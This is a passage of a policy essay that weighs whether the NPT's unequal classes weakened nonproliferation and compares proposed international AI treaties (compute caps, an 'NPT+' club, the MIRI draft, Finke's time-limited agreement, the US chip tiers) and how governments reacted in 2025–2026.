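A non-nuclear state that gives up the bomb gains something if its neighbours give it up too. The choice can be written as a simple comparison. Let *B* be the value to a government of its neighbour not having nuclear weapons, and *p* the amount by which the treaty raises the chance of this. Let *V* be the value of keeping its own option to build a bomb, after subtracting what a bomb would cost, and *R* the cost of accepting an inferior status. Staying in the treaty is worthwhile if

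*pB* > *V* + *R*.

Brazil can strongly dislike China's privileges (a large *R*) and still stay in the treaty because it values Argentina's restraint more. For Fiji, which has no use for a bomb, *V* is zero or less. More resentment would drive out only those governments that were already close to leaving. A government could also leave if *p* fell because it stopped believing that the treaty held its neighbours back.

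Jeffrey Kaplow's research suggests that confidence in other states' compliance matters a great deal. In *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), he studied how Australia and Switzerland decided to ratify the treaty, and tested his explanation on membership data for other countries. He found that governments are reluctant to give up nuclear weapons without assurance that others will comply, and that signs of an effective regime provide that assurance. Kaplow argues that members also become more likely to comply as time passes with few violations, and more likely to cheat if they see widespread cheating. He supports this with Japan's repeated consideration of the bomb and with data on members' weapons programmes.

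On this evidence, cheating by another non-nuclear state may threaten the treaty more than a new missile in one of the five recognised arsenals. North Korea's bomb gives Japan more reason to reconsider its position than Britain's decision to raise its warhead ceiling does.

Coe and Vaynman (2015) explain why a treaty can survive even if some states would rather leave. Their article, "Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime", uses a game-theoretic model, a mathematical description of how states choose when each one's best move depends on what the others do. In the model, most states prefer a world with few nuclear powers and comply willingly. A few want the bomb anyway, and the superpowers must coerce them. This is feasible only because those states are few. The superpowers must also act together, or one would bear the burden of enforcement while the other took advantage.

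The theory combines two popular accounts of the NPT, as a fair bargain and as a cartel run by the strong. Coe and Vaynman tested it against records of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, and concluded that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, unfairness could also harm the ban without turning most members against it. If resentment moved a few capable states from the willing group to the unwilling one, enforcement would take more resources and the superpowers might give it up. They did not test whether this has happened.

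The reviewers in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017) mostly admired Coe and Vaynman's article. Coe and Vaynman trace the collusion to the trouble that newly nuclear France and China had caused within their alliances, but the historian Leopoldo Nuti thought it arose more from Soviet fear of a West German bomb and from each superpower's ability, by the 1960s, to devastate the other. Julia Macdonald found the argument convincing for the Cold War but asked what would happen if the United States became unwilling to enforce the ban, or if China did not cooperate as the Soviet Union had.

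### Alliances, pressure and cost

Many non-nuclear states would probably have refrained from building nuclear weapons under almost any treaty. Some have allies with nuclear weapons. Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing a 2014 collection of studies, report that Bleek and Eric Lorber found evidence that an ally's promise of nuclear protection reduces a state's incentive to build its own bomb. Other states have much to lose from sanctions. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that a civil nuclear programme makes a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder to pursue, because outsiders are more likely to detect a secret weapons effort alongside it and sanctions do more harm to a country that depends on foreign fuel and equipment.

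American pressure made South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on the United States, abandon their weapons work, but it failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. A reviewer in the forum quotes Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, as saying that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". The United States needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

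This kind of pressure is becoming harder to apply. Bell and co-authors (2023) argue that the factors behind past American success are all declining, so Washington will have to "pay more" for non-proliferation deals. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warned in January 2026 that great-power competition is eroding the cooperation the regime has depended on.

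In the dispute over Iran, Russia and China voted against the September referral. Resentment of second-class status can hardly explain their votes, because the treaty recognises both as nuclear-weapon states. Much of the present weakness in enforcement therefore comes from disagreements among the nuclear-weapon states, and treating other states more fairly would not settle them.

### Does disarmament buy cooperation?

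Knopf's best argument for a link concerns smaller acts of cooperation, not decisions to build a bomb. The five recognized nuclear states have asked non-nuclear states to accept new duties, such as stricter inspections and limits on fuel technology, without keeping their own promises. According to the Belfer Center summary, research shows that unequal treatment can provoke strong emotional reactions. Governments might then refuse to help enforce the treaty, even though they would be worse off if others got the bomb.

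Laboratory studies of bargaining support the idea that people will accept a loss rather than an unfair deal. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. People still often reject very uneven offers. But a diplomat who refuses to support sanctions on a state suspected of cheating also puts friendly neighbours in danger, which a player in the game does not have to consider.

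Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, used data from 1945 to 2011 to compare the size of the American arsenal with whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether states gave sensitive nuclear help to non-nuclear countries, and how governments voted on proliferation in the Security Council. He found no relationship between arsenal size and any of these.

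This counts against the simple claim that fewer American warheads bring better compliance. It is weaker evidence against Knopf's version, because Knopf holds that non-nuclear states pay less attention to the number of warheads than to signs that the five intend to keep nuclear weapons forever. The data also contain less information than they appear to, because they cover many countries each year but only one American arsenal, so the main variable has just 67 yearly values. The Security Council is also an odd place to look for the views of the non-nuclear majority, since the five hold a third of its seats.

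The Security Council's votes on sanctions against Iran allow a useful comparison between two US presidents with different records on disarmament. The Council adopted the first three rounds while George W. Bush was president. His administration had disowned several of the disarmament steps agreed in 2000. It adopted the fourth under Barack Obama, who had called for a world without nuclear weapons and signed New START. That round passed twelve days after the successful Review Conference of 2010.

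| Sanctions vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| March 2007 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| March 2008 | 14 | 0 | 1 (Indonesia) |
| June 2010 | 12 | 2 (Brazil, Turkey) | 1 (Lebanon) |

Support for sanctions on Iran fell as the American record on disarmament improved, the opposite of what we would expect if disarmament increased support. The fall could also be explained by the harsher sanctions proposed in 2010, or by the fuel deal Brazil and Turkey had just negotiated with Iran. But these explanations also suggest that governments were thinking mainly about Iran.

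Ford made a similar case in New Paradigms Forum's *The Incoherence of "Disarmament versus Nonproliferation"*. He accepted that American disarmament policy might have improved the atmosphere at treaty meetings but found no government that had changed its position because of it. In 2012 the Non-Aligned Movement, meeting in Tehran, unanimously endorsed Iran's reading of the treaty. Ford's point is strong, although Obama's policy was an imperfect test. Knopf considered the test ban an especially strong signal, but the Senate never ratified it, and Obama promised large sums to renew the American arsenal while he sought votes for New START.

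Inspections provide the clearest evidence that resentment reduces cooperation. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme from them, some of it beside buildings they had visited. The IAEA responded with the additional protocol, which widened inspectors' access. It is voluntary, so a government can refuse it without breaking the treaty. Brazil said in its 2008 defence strategy that it would accept no further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Egypt also refuses the protocol, mainly because Israel remains outside the treaty.

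Brazil had other reasons to refuse the protocol, since it wanted to protect the design of its enrichment centrifuges and was developing a nuclear-powered submarine. Its stated condition may have been sincere, a convenient excuse or some of both, and it could be tested only if the five nuclear-weapon states disarmed enough to meet it. About 140 states have brought the protocol into force despite the unmet pledge to disarm, so any effect of resentment is limited to a minority. Brazil and Egypt, which are in that minority, have not built nuclear weapons.

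Resentment has less effect on export controls because these controls do not need the consent of the countries they restrict. The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group set its rules. When non-nuclear states complain about these rules, it is usually because they feel cut off from civil technology, not because of Article VI. A resentful state could do more damage if it became a supplier and ignored the rules.

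The Review Conferences are a poor measure of resentment over unequal treatment. This year's failed mainly over Iran, as Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also concludes. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* reports that delegations were smaller than usual and that only four countries sent a minister to give their opening statement. Some governments may be losing faith in the treaty, but small foreign ministries may also have decided that their staff were more useful elsewhere than at a month-long conference with little hope of a result.

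Recent opinion research doesn't settle whether unequal treatment has weakened the ban. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (2026) reports a survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries, carried out in June 2023. It scored each person's support for deterrence and for disarmament separately, each from zero to three. In every country, a majority held some views in favour of each. Someone who supported the treaty banning nuclear weapons, for example, could also want their own country to build them. But two of the three deterrence questions were about American nuclear strikes in defence of allies, so a high deterrence score doesn't necessarily mean that a person wanted a national bomb. The scores also don't measure whether people thought the NPT was unfair, or whether this affected their support for its ban on spreading nuclear weapons.

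### What so few cases can show

The evidence supports the claim that the unmet disarmament pledge has caused resentment. There is also some evidence that this resentment has weakened cooperation, mostly on inspections, though it comes mostly from governments' own statements. There is no clear case of a country getting the bomb because other states were too resentful to enforce the treaty. Weak inspections helped Iraq hide its programme, but they were weak because of how governments had designed them, before anyone asked the non-nuclear states to accept stricter ones.

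The absence of such a case is only modestly reassuring, because nuclear proliferation is so rare. Suppose resentment of the treaty's terms were strong enough that, on average, three members would have built a bomb since 1970. If their decisions were independent, there would still be about a 20 per cent chance that one or none would have done so. The actual count is one, so it is hard to tell from the record whether the treaty is very effective or considerably less so. In reality, one country's bomb can frighten its neighbours into building their own, so the decisions are not independent and the record is even harder to interpret.

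Researchers also have no members on equal terms to use as a comparison, because every non-nuclear member has lived under the same two classes since it joined. They can study what happened when the five nuclear states disarmed faster or slower, but not what would have happened under a treaty like the one Trivedi proposed. India might have signed that treaty, but the superpowers might have put less effort into enforcing it because it also restricted them.

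For most of the treaty's life, Washington and Moscow also worked together to stop other states from getting the bomb, even when they were enemies in almost everything else. The ban survived considerable resentment under those conditions, but this is much weaker evidence of how it would fare if the great powers stopped enforcing it and it depended mainly on the goodwill of the states it restricts.

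## Which proposed limits on AI would create two classes of state?

Only one of the main proposals to limit AI by treaty would openly divide states as the NPT does. It would let a few major powers develop the most advanced systems and bar everyone else from doing so. Most of the others would set the same limit for every member, but one of these would give the United States and China control over the rules, and several would let states keep AI models that nobody else may build. All of the proposals come from researchers, and no government has adopted any of them.

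Developers make an AI model by training it on large amounts of data, which takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. They measure this computation in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. A treaty can therefore limit the computation used in training, the chips, or the abilities of the finished model.

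### Who may build what

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes a plan modelled on the NPT, which it calls "NPT+". A small club of major powers would have advanced AI and agree among themselves on how to use it. Members would have wide latitude over how powerful to make their own systems. They would keep the technology from other states through export controls and similar pressure, but would give those states some of the economic benefits in return, perhaps by letting them use the club's models over the internet. The paper acknowledges that this could split the world into "haves" and "have-nots", and says there is "probably no way to avoid a stratified international system" if only some nations may have the technology.

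They take the plan seriously because of how great powers have behaved. In a list of arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century, they found no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. (When states banned biological weapons, they already had a better deterrent in nuclear weapons.) A club also needs less intrusive inspection, since tracking goods across borders is easier than watching a rival's laboratories. But they think it would be enough only if the temptation to take risks fades as AI improves. If every more powerful system still seems worth the risk, having fewer developers only makes an accident less likely in any given year. They therefore do not recommend NPT+ over all the alternatives. They also note that small countries already depend on large ones for AI, because large countries have an advantage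 in developing it, and that this will probably continue with or without a treaty.

The proposal in Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would divide states by their access to imported chips. Members of a "Secure Chips Agreement" would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that an international agency had found to be regulating AI properly. This condition is closer to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's demand for comprehensive safeguards than to the looser rule in Article III of the NPT.

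A state could move into the upper class by improving its regulation, whereas India cannot do so under the NPT because it had not tested a nuclear device by 1967. This difference answers much of the complaint that status is arbitrary. But Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. The main links in the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so the sellers and their allies would be judging the buyers, few of which could withhold anything comparable in return.

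Belfield expects critics to say his plan creates an "unfair divide", as they say of the NPT, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as buyers that might resent it. He replies that American export controls already shut China out of the market for advanced chips, and his plan would at least give it a way back in. This answers China's objection, but not that of a country that can buy the chips now and would have to qualify for them under the plan.

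A compute cap limits the leading states too. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a complete draft agreement with fifteen articles. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop the development of AI much more intelligent than people, which it expects would kill everyone. Under their draft, no member could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips.

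The draft would create two classes of state, members and non-members, though Scher and colleagues want every country to join. Non-members would be much worse off, because only members could own or operate the chips and factories that might lead to superintelligence. Any state that tried to build superintelligence could face sabotage or military attack, whether or not it had signed.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a draft co-written with Akash Wasil, used the same figure of 10^24 FLOP two years earlier. It goes further in one respect, because it bans possessing and using models above the cap as well as developing them.

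One proposal would exempt a single laboratory from such a cap. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose that one international institution be the only place in the world where anyone may develop advanced AI, with the benefits shared equitably among the signatories. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals against extinction risks, would also have this institution enforce the cap on everyone else. No signatory would formally outrank another, because the privilege would belong to a shared laboratory. Their equality in practice would depend greatly on which governments ran the laboratory, which country housed its computers and who saw its results first.

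The dispute over the exemption is mostly about safety. If the danger comes from rivals racing each other, a single laboratory helps because it has nobody to race. Opponents answer that a cap is needed because nobody, whether a company or an international laboratory, knows how to build such systems safely. They add that governments will more readily accept a limit that applies to everyone than one that exempts responsible actors. The opponents have the better argument as long as nobody knows how to build the systems safely. Miotti's treaty offers a compromise of sorts, under which members would negotiate to create an international agency that could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

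### Who inspects, and who changes the rules

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would accept the same cap as everyone else and the same continuous monitoring of their large chip clusters, which is more than the NPT requires of the five nuclear-weapon states. An American, Chinese or Brazilian company that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Brazil would have no inspector with a say over anyone's training.

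The two countries would have many other powers that Brazil would lack:

- They would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, and either could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the system.
- A challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected secret site, would need the consent of both, so each could block an inspection on its own soil.
- The technical body would have to pass them everything it learned.
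- They would supply the interviewers and auditors who check on AI researchers in other countries.
- No member could buy equipment for making AI chips unless both agreed.

They would also pay for the system, since the regular budget would come from the council's members.

Their most striking power is control over amendments. Other members could suggest changes, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the council agreed on it. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that revisions need "substantial support from the parties", but the article requires only the council's consensus, which at first means agreement between the United States and China. Those two governments could therefore rewrite the AI agreement for every member, while the five nuclear-weapon states can only block changes to the NPT.

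Scher and colleagues defend this on two grounds. The first is that the technical limits may have to change quickly. But another article already lets the head of the technical body change the limits immediately for thirty days in an emergency, so speed is a poor reason to let two governments amend the whole agreement. The second is that no agreement can work without the United States and China, which is true and is a better reason for their vetoes. Scher and colleagues leave open which other states might later join the council.

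The cap doesn't depend on this arrangement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book making MIRI's case to the general public, has the same limits on training but would be governed differently. An international agency would approve training runs, instead of inspectors from Washington and Beijing. Every member would have one vote in a yearly conference that sets policy. A fifteen-seat council would decide most matters by majority, with no vetoes. Ten of its seats would be elected, and the other five would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the NPT's nuclear-weapon states. This is hard to justify by their importance to AI, since Britain and France would have guaranteed seats while the Netherlands and South Korea, which are vital to making the chips, would not.

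Miotti's treaty gives no state a special role in setting the cap. A yearly conference of all members would review the cap, though the text doesn't specify how many must agree to change it. But members would report suspected violations to the Security Council, where the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states have vetoes.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) takes a cap like MIRI's as given and asks when it should end. Finke supposes that China and the members of NATO have signed, while some states with weaker AI industries have not. On that assumption, India would again be outside the agreement, this time with Japan and Brazil.

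The table compares the proposals. "MIRI draft" is the 2025 agreement and "book draft" is the version on the book's website.

| Proposal | Who may build the most advanced AI | Who is inspected | Who can change the rules | Existing systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT+ | A club of major powers | Mainly states outside the club | Mainly the club | The club keeps and improves them |
| Secure Chips Agreement | States with certified regulation | States that want to import advanced chips | The participating states | Owners keep their chips, which soon become outdated |
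| MIRI draft | Nobody, above 10^24 FLOP | All members | The United States and China, at first | Members keep models and chips, with limits on retraining |
| Book draft | Nobody, above 10^24 FLOP | All members | For the cap, a council of fifteen, by majority | Members keep them, with the same limits |
| Miotti's treaty | Nobody, above 10^24 FLOP | All members | A yearly conference, later an agency | Banned if above the cap |
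| Cap with MAGIC | One international laboratory | All signatories | The signatories review the cap yearly | The moratorium is on development |
| Finke's five-year limit | Nobody, above an agreed limit | Signatories | Signatories, advised by a new organisation | States may go on using them |

### The same ban, with and without old models

A rule that is identical for every state can still preserve a hierarchy if it covers only future actions. States that acted earlier keep what they gained, and the rule stops the others from catching up. Trivedi's 1967 proposal to ban new nuclear weapons but not existing ones would have had this effect.

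Whether a cap on AI training creates two classes of state depends heavily on what happens to existing models. Suppose states A and B both join a treaty that bans new training above 10^24 FLOP. State A already has a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 300 times the cap, and State B has none. The 300 is an assumption, but a reasonable one. In 2024, Belfield classed runs above 10^26 FLOP as larger than any so far, and thought that runs of 10^29 FLOP might be possible by 2030.

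Training methods also improve, so developers need less computation each year to reach the same ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Epoch AI, which collects data on AI models, that the amount needed falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model trained at the cap in two years would be as good as one trained today with nine times the computation. The table shows how much computation it would take to build each state's best model with today's methods.

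| What happens to A's old model | A's best model | B's best model | A's lead at the start | A's lead after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps it | 3 × 10^26 | 10^24 | 300 times | 33 times |
| A shuts it down | 10^24 | 10^24 | None | None |
| A makes it available to all | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | None | None |

(A lead of 300 times in computation does not mean that a model is 300 times as able. Ability rises much more slowly than computation does.)

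The MIRI draft follows the first row. Members could keep and run existing models of any size, and retrain them with up to 10^23 FLOP at a time. Scher and colleagues explain that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many, so nobody could now stop people from using those models.

Those published models help State B. Epoch AI estimates that training two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If State B downloads gpt-oss-120B, State A's lead falls from 300 times to 60 times before either state trains a new model.

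But the explanation does not fit models that exist only on a company's own servers, because the company's government could order it to switch them off. State A's most advanced model is likely to be one of these. Scher and colleagues would keep them too, because they are useful and because, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that running them could bring superintelligence much closer. Models have become far more capable since then, so the second reason is weaker now. The same clause would protect a greater privilege the longer governments wait for an agreement.

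Miotti's treaty follows the second row. It would end the lead on paper, and it is the safest choice if the old model is itself dangerous. Complying would be hard for State A, whose businesses and government offices may depend on the model. Compliance is also hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but a company could delete its model in front of them and keep a copy elsewhere. They would have to look for signs that someone was running it. A hidden copy would also be worth more to State A once everyone else had given theirs up.

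None of the drafts clearly follows the third row. Emery-Xu and colleagues come close by suggesting access over the internet, which would let State B use the model while State A kept the weights. State A could then cut State B off in a dispute. If State A handed over the weights instead, it could not take them back, and each recipient would give criminals another place to steal them from. The MIRI draft is cautious about sharing. It specifies that when the technical body tests newly trained models, members "will not gain access to AI models they did not train" unless the owner agrees.

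An old AI model is in one way a longer-lasting privilege than an old bomb. Under Trivedi's treaty, the superpowers could not have built new warheads to replace their aging ones. A model does not wear out, and its owner can copy it at almost no cost. It loses its value only when others can build something as good.

Even so, a cap that lets State A keep its old models may leave State B better off than no treaty. If State A trained a model with 10^29 FLOP and State B stayed at 10^24, State A would lead by a factor of 100,000 instead of 300.

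### How better methods change the gap

In the first row, State A's lead disappears after a little over five years, because five years of improvement at this rate make a given amount of computation 243 times as valuable. The lead would last somewhat longer if State A also used the new methods to retrain its old model, or used that model to generate training material for new ones.

Supporters of a cap do not want this to happen, because once a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is as powerful as State A's old one, the cap no longer prevents what it was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues would respond by restricting research into better methods. If the restrictions stopped all progress, State A would keep its 300-fold lead indefinitely. If they only slowed progress, so that a given amount of computation became 1.3 times as effective each year instead of three times, State B would need about 22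 years to catch up.

The members could instead lower the cap as methods improved, as Miotti's treaty anticipates. This would have the same effect on State B. If they cut the cap to a third each year, new models would never get better, and State A's old model would stay just as far ahead. After four years the cap would be about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. By Scher and colleagues' assumptions, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do that much training in nine days. Inspectors would therefore have to look for very small groups of chips.

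The measures that keep a compute cap effective therefore also preserve the old models' privileged status. A treaty can avoid this by shutting the old models down or sharing them, but both options have the risks described above.

### Unequal stocks of chips

State A also has an advantage in chips. Suppose it has 100,000 H100s, as many as one of the very largest data centres, and State B has 1,000. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would need two years for a run of 10^24 FLOP. The times below are based on that figure, but real runs would take longer because large groups of chips do not work together perfectly.

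| Task | State A, 100,000 chips | State B, 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| One training run at the cap | 3 hours | 12 days |
| A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, if the treaty ended today | 35 days | 9.6 years |
| A model equally good, if the treaty ended in two years | 4 days | 13 months |

Under the cap, both states can train models of the same size, but State A can train a hundred times as many, for different uses, and run about a hundred times as many copies at once. Sharing the old model would not change that. If a copy can do the work of a programmer or an analyst, State A's advantage is much more than symbolic.

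The bottom two rows matter most for security. Better methods cut both states' times by the same factor, so State A remains a hundred times as fast. But State B, which had no realistic chance of building such a model, could now build one in about a year, and State A could break out of the agreement in less than a week.

Neither Belfield's agreement nor the MIRI draft would take existing chips from their owners. Under Belfield's agreement, a state that lost access to new chips would still fall behind, because chips go out of date within a few years. The MIRI draft would move all but the smallest groups of chips into monitored buildings, and members could normally buy more. But the council could limit the world's yearly production of AI chips to what members need for replacements and "modest expansion". If each state replaces what it has, State A will still have a hundred times as many chips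 as State B in ten years. State B could not easily build its own factories either, because it would need both Washington and Beijing to approve the equipment.

Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for limits of this kind, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. The treaty is a good example of leading powers accepting a limit below what they already had. It also gave the five navies unequal shares of the permitted tonnage, the largest going to Britain and the United States.

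### Limiting ability instead of computation

A compute cap limits the computation used to build a model. Under a capability freeze, no one may build a model more capable than an agreed level, regardless of how much computation it takes.

If the members set the level at the ability of State A's old model, State A may not improve on that model, but State B may lawfully catch up by building one just as good. State B would still need the chips, and with 1,000 of them it would take 9.6 years at today's methods. Better methods would shorten that time, since nobody would lower State B's limit to cancel them out. A freeze at a lower level would treat the two states equally from the start if it also applied to old models, but it would have the same flaw as the compute cap if it applied only to new ones.

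A freeze at State A's level carries a safety risk, because each state that caught up would be another with a model at the most dangerous permitted level. A government that worries most about misuse might therefore prefer the compute cap, even if it had no wish to protect State A's lead.

Finke considers limits on particular abilities, such as copying itself without human help or carrying out cyberattacks at a certain level. In principle these limits could be permanent, because they would target the danger itself and would not need loosening as research advanced. But nobody has yet defined them in a way that a determined developer could not get around, and governments may disagree about which abilities are too valuable to give up. Scher and colleagues would also rather limit ability, but they chose to limit computation because inspectors can estimate it before training, when nobody can reliably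 predict what a model will be able to do. If a freeze relied on tests after training, inspectors might discover a violation only when the dangerous model already existed.

### When the limits end

An unequal arrangement is easier to accept if it is temporary. The MIRI draft would last indefinitely, though Scher and colleagues intend it to continue only until the dangers have passed. They suggest conditions for lifting it, such as a record of solving safety problems over several years, but do not include them in the articles.

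Finke recommends a term of five years. In that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the signatories could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. The excluded states in the example might find this easier to accept than the NPT's indefinite extension. Five years is also almost long enough for State B to match State A's old model, if research into better methods continues. But State A would still have a hundred times as many chips as State B on the day the treaty ended, and could be ahead again within weeks.

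The rules on leaving early differ even more. Under the MIRI draft, a state must give twelve months' notice and, before it leaves, hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters. These requirements apply to the United States and China too, but it is hard to see who could make either comply.

Finke would let a signatory leave on four months' notice and keep its chips. The notice period is short because Finke expects signatories to fear that an outside state that was well behind could acquire enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and start building a data centre to house them. Such a model would put that state on roughly equal terms with the leaders. Finke writes that the signatories should have "enough time to stay ahead of the non-signatory". According to the Epoch AI figures that Finke cites, the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four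 months, so a signatory that gave notice when construction began could resume larger training runs by the time the outside state was ready.

The outside state would not have broken any promise, and its model would be no larger than the treaty allowed the signatories to build. The signatories would be leaving because the outside state had caught up. Finke is describing what governments would probably demand before signing. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building advanced AI. As long as one does, the limit would bind the leading states only while it did not reduce their lead.

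## Would states make the same charge against an AI agreement, and could its design answer it?

Many governments complain that a few countries control AI, but apparently none has yet compared a limit on AI with the NPT. India, the NPT's most persistent critic, had an obvious occasion to do so in January 2025, when the United States sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced AI chips and put India in the middle one.

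### The American chip tiers

The Biden administration issued this rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a week before it left office. Eighteen close allies could keep buying chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Everyone else, including India, Brazil, Israel and Poland, faced limits. The tiers differed from the NPT's classes, since Germany and Japan, which are non-nuclear-weapon states, were at the top, and China and Russia, which are nuclear-weapon states, were at the bottom.

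A Carnegie Endowment study (2025) put India's limit at 50,000 chips, or about 17,000 of the newest and most powerful ones. The limit was not absolute, and *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (Sahu and Rao, 2025) listed four routes by which India could still buy chips. But according to MP-IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, a middle-tier country that wanted more computing power had to align its policies with American export controls.

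India's government responded cautiously, saying it was assessing the effects (Rediff Money's *India Assesses Impact of US AI Chip Export Restrictions* (2025)), and then sought revisions as Donald Trump took office (Analytics India Magazine's *Will India's Semiconductor Dreams Get a Boost Under the New US Govt?*). The complaint about status came from outside the government. In *The AI Diffusion Framework Was Repealed. What Does This Mean For India?* (2025), the Takshashila Institution complained that the rule treated middle-tier countries as followers rather than partners.

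The European Union also objected, because the rule put many member states, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle tier. Two EU commissioners said that Europeans were no security risk to the United States, Evertiq reported. That is an argument for moving Poland up a tier, and someone could make it while believing the tiers themselves were fair.

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. India and the United States later issued a joint statement promising much more trade in AI chips, according to News Arena India. India had regained access to reactor fuel in a similar way in 2008, through an arrangement with Washington that did not help other excluded states.

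The episode is weak evidence of how states would react to a treaty. The rule lasted four months and never took full effect, and a government that expects a new president to relax a rule has little reason to denounce it. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that middle-tier countries would quietly move away from American control, partly by adopting models with freely downloadable weights, which the rule did not cover. Countries that objected to the NPT had no comparably easy way to obtain nuclear weapons.

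### What governments said in 2026

By September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were calling for slower development, which gave governments an actual proposal for restraint to respond to. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, came closest to making the charge of nuclear apartheid. He told the UN Security Council that Pakistan took these calls seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). He warned that if a few states set the pace and held others back, safety could become a strategy of exclusion (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026). He did not mention the NPT, which Pakistan has never joined.

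Dar's complaint was mostly about who decides, and other governments shared it. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every state should have the chance to shape the rules because AI will affect them all. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked for an African stake in the rules and pointed to the continent's minerals. The Democratic Republic of Congo's prime minister mentioned cobalt, though it probably doesn't give Congo nearly as much influence over chipmaking as the Netherlands has.

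India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, claimed that each nation has a right to develop its own models. An agreement that allowed only approved developers would directly violate that right, while a compute cap would leave India free to build any model below the limit. The voluntary declaration from India's AI summit in February 2026 also stressed wider access to AI. In July 2025, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the leaders of the BRICS group that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries.

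China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that exclusive "small circles" in technology harm the development of smaller countries, according to Yicai (2026). China cannot buy the best American chips, but under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement it would control the rules together with the United States, and smaller countries could then make the same complaint about China. China once made a similar charge against the NPT, calling it a fraud, but stopped once it was ready to join as a nuclear-weapon state.

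Some governments object to restraint itself. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, refused to surrender his country's technological future "to paranoia", and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed regulating AI in advance. A fairer treaty would not satisfy either of them. Finland and Norway, by contrast, want more restraint. They appealed for countries to test models before release and explore an international institution, and 22 leaders supported the appeal at its launch. Ireland played a similar part in 1958 when, as a small state without the bomb, it asked for a ban.

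The United States rejected international controls on AI at the same Security Council meeting, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that the G20, meeting in North Carolina earlier that month, had agreed on principles meant to speed up innovation. Britain hopes to win the G20's support for its proposed Manchester Compact in 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which retells a report by Politico, describes the plan as four principles of oversight and names American reservations and Chinese ambitions as obstacles. Britain presented the plan only on 30 November, so it is too early to judge the response. The compact would not limit who may build what, and the American and Chinese governments have published no such limit from their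 own talks, so other states have had none to attack.

### Who makes the nuclear comparison

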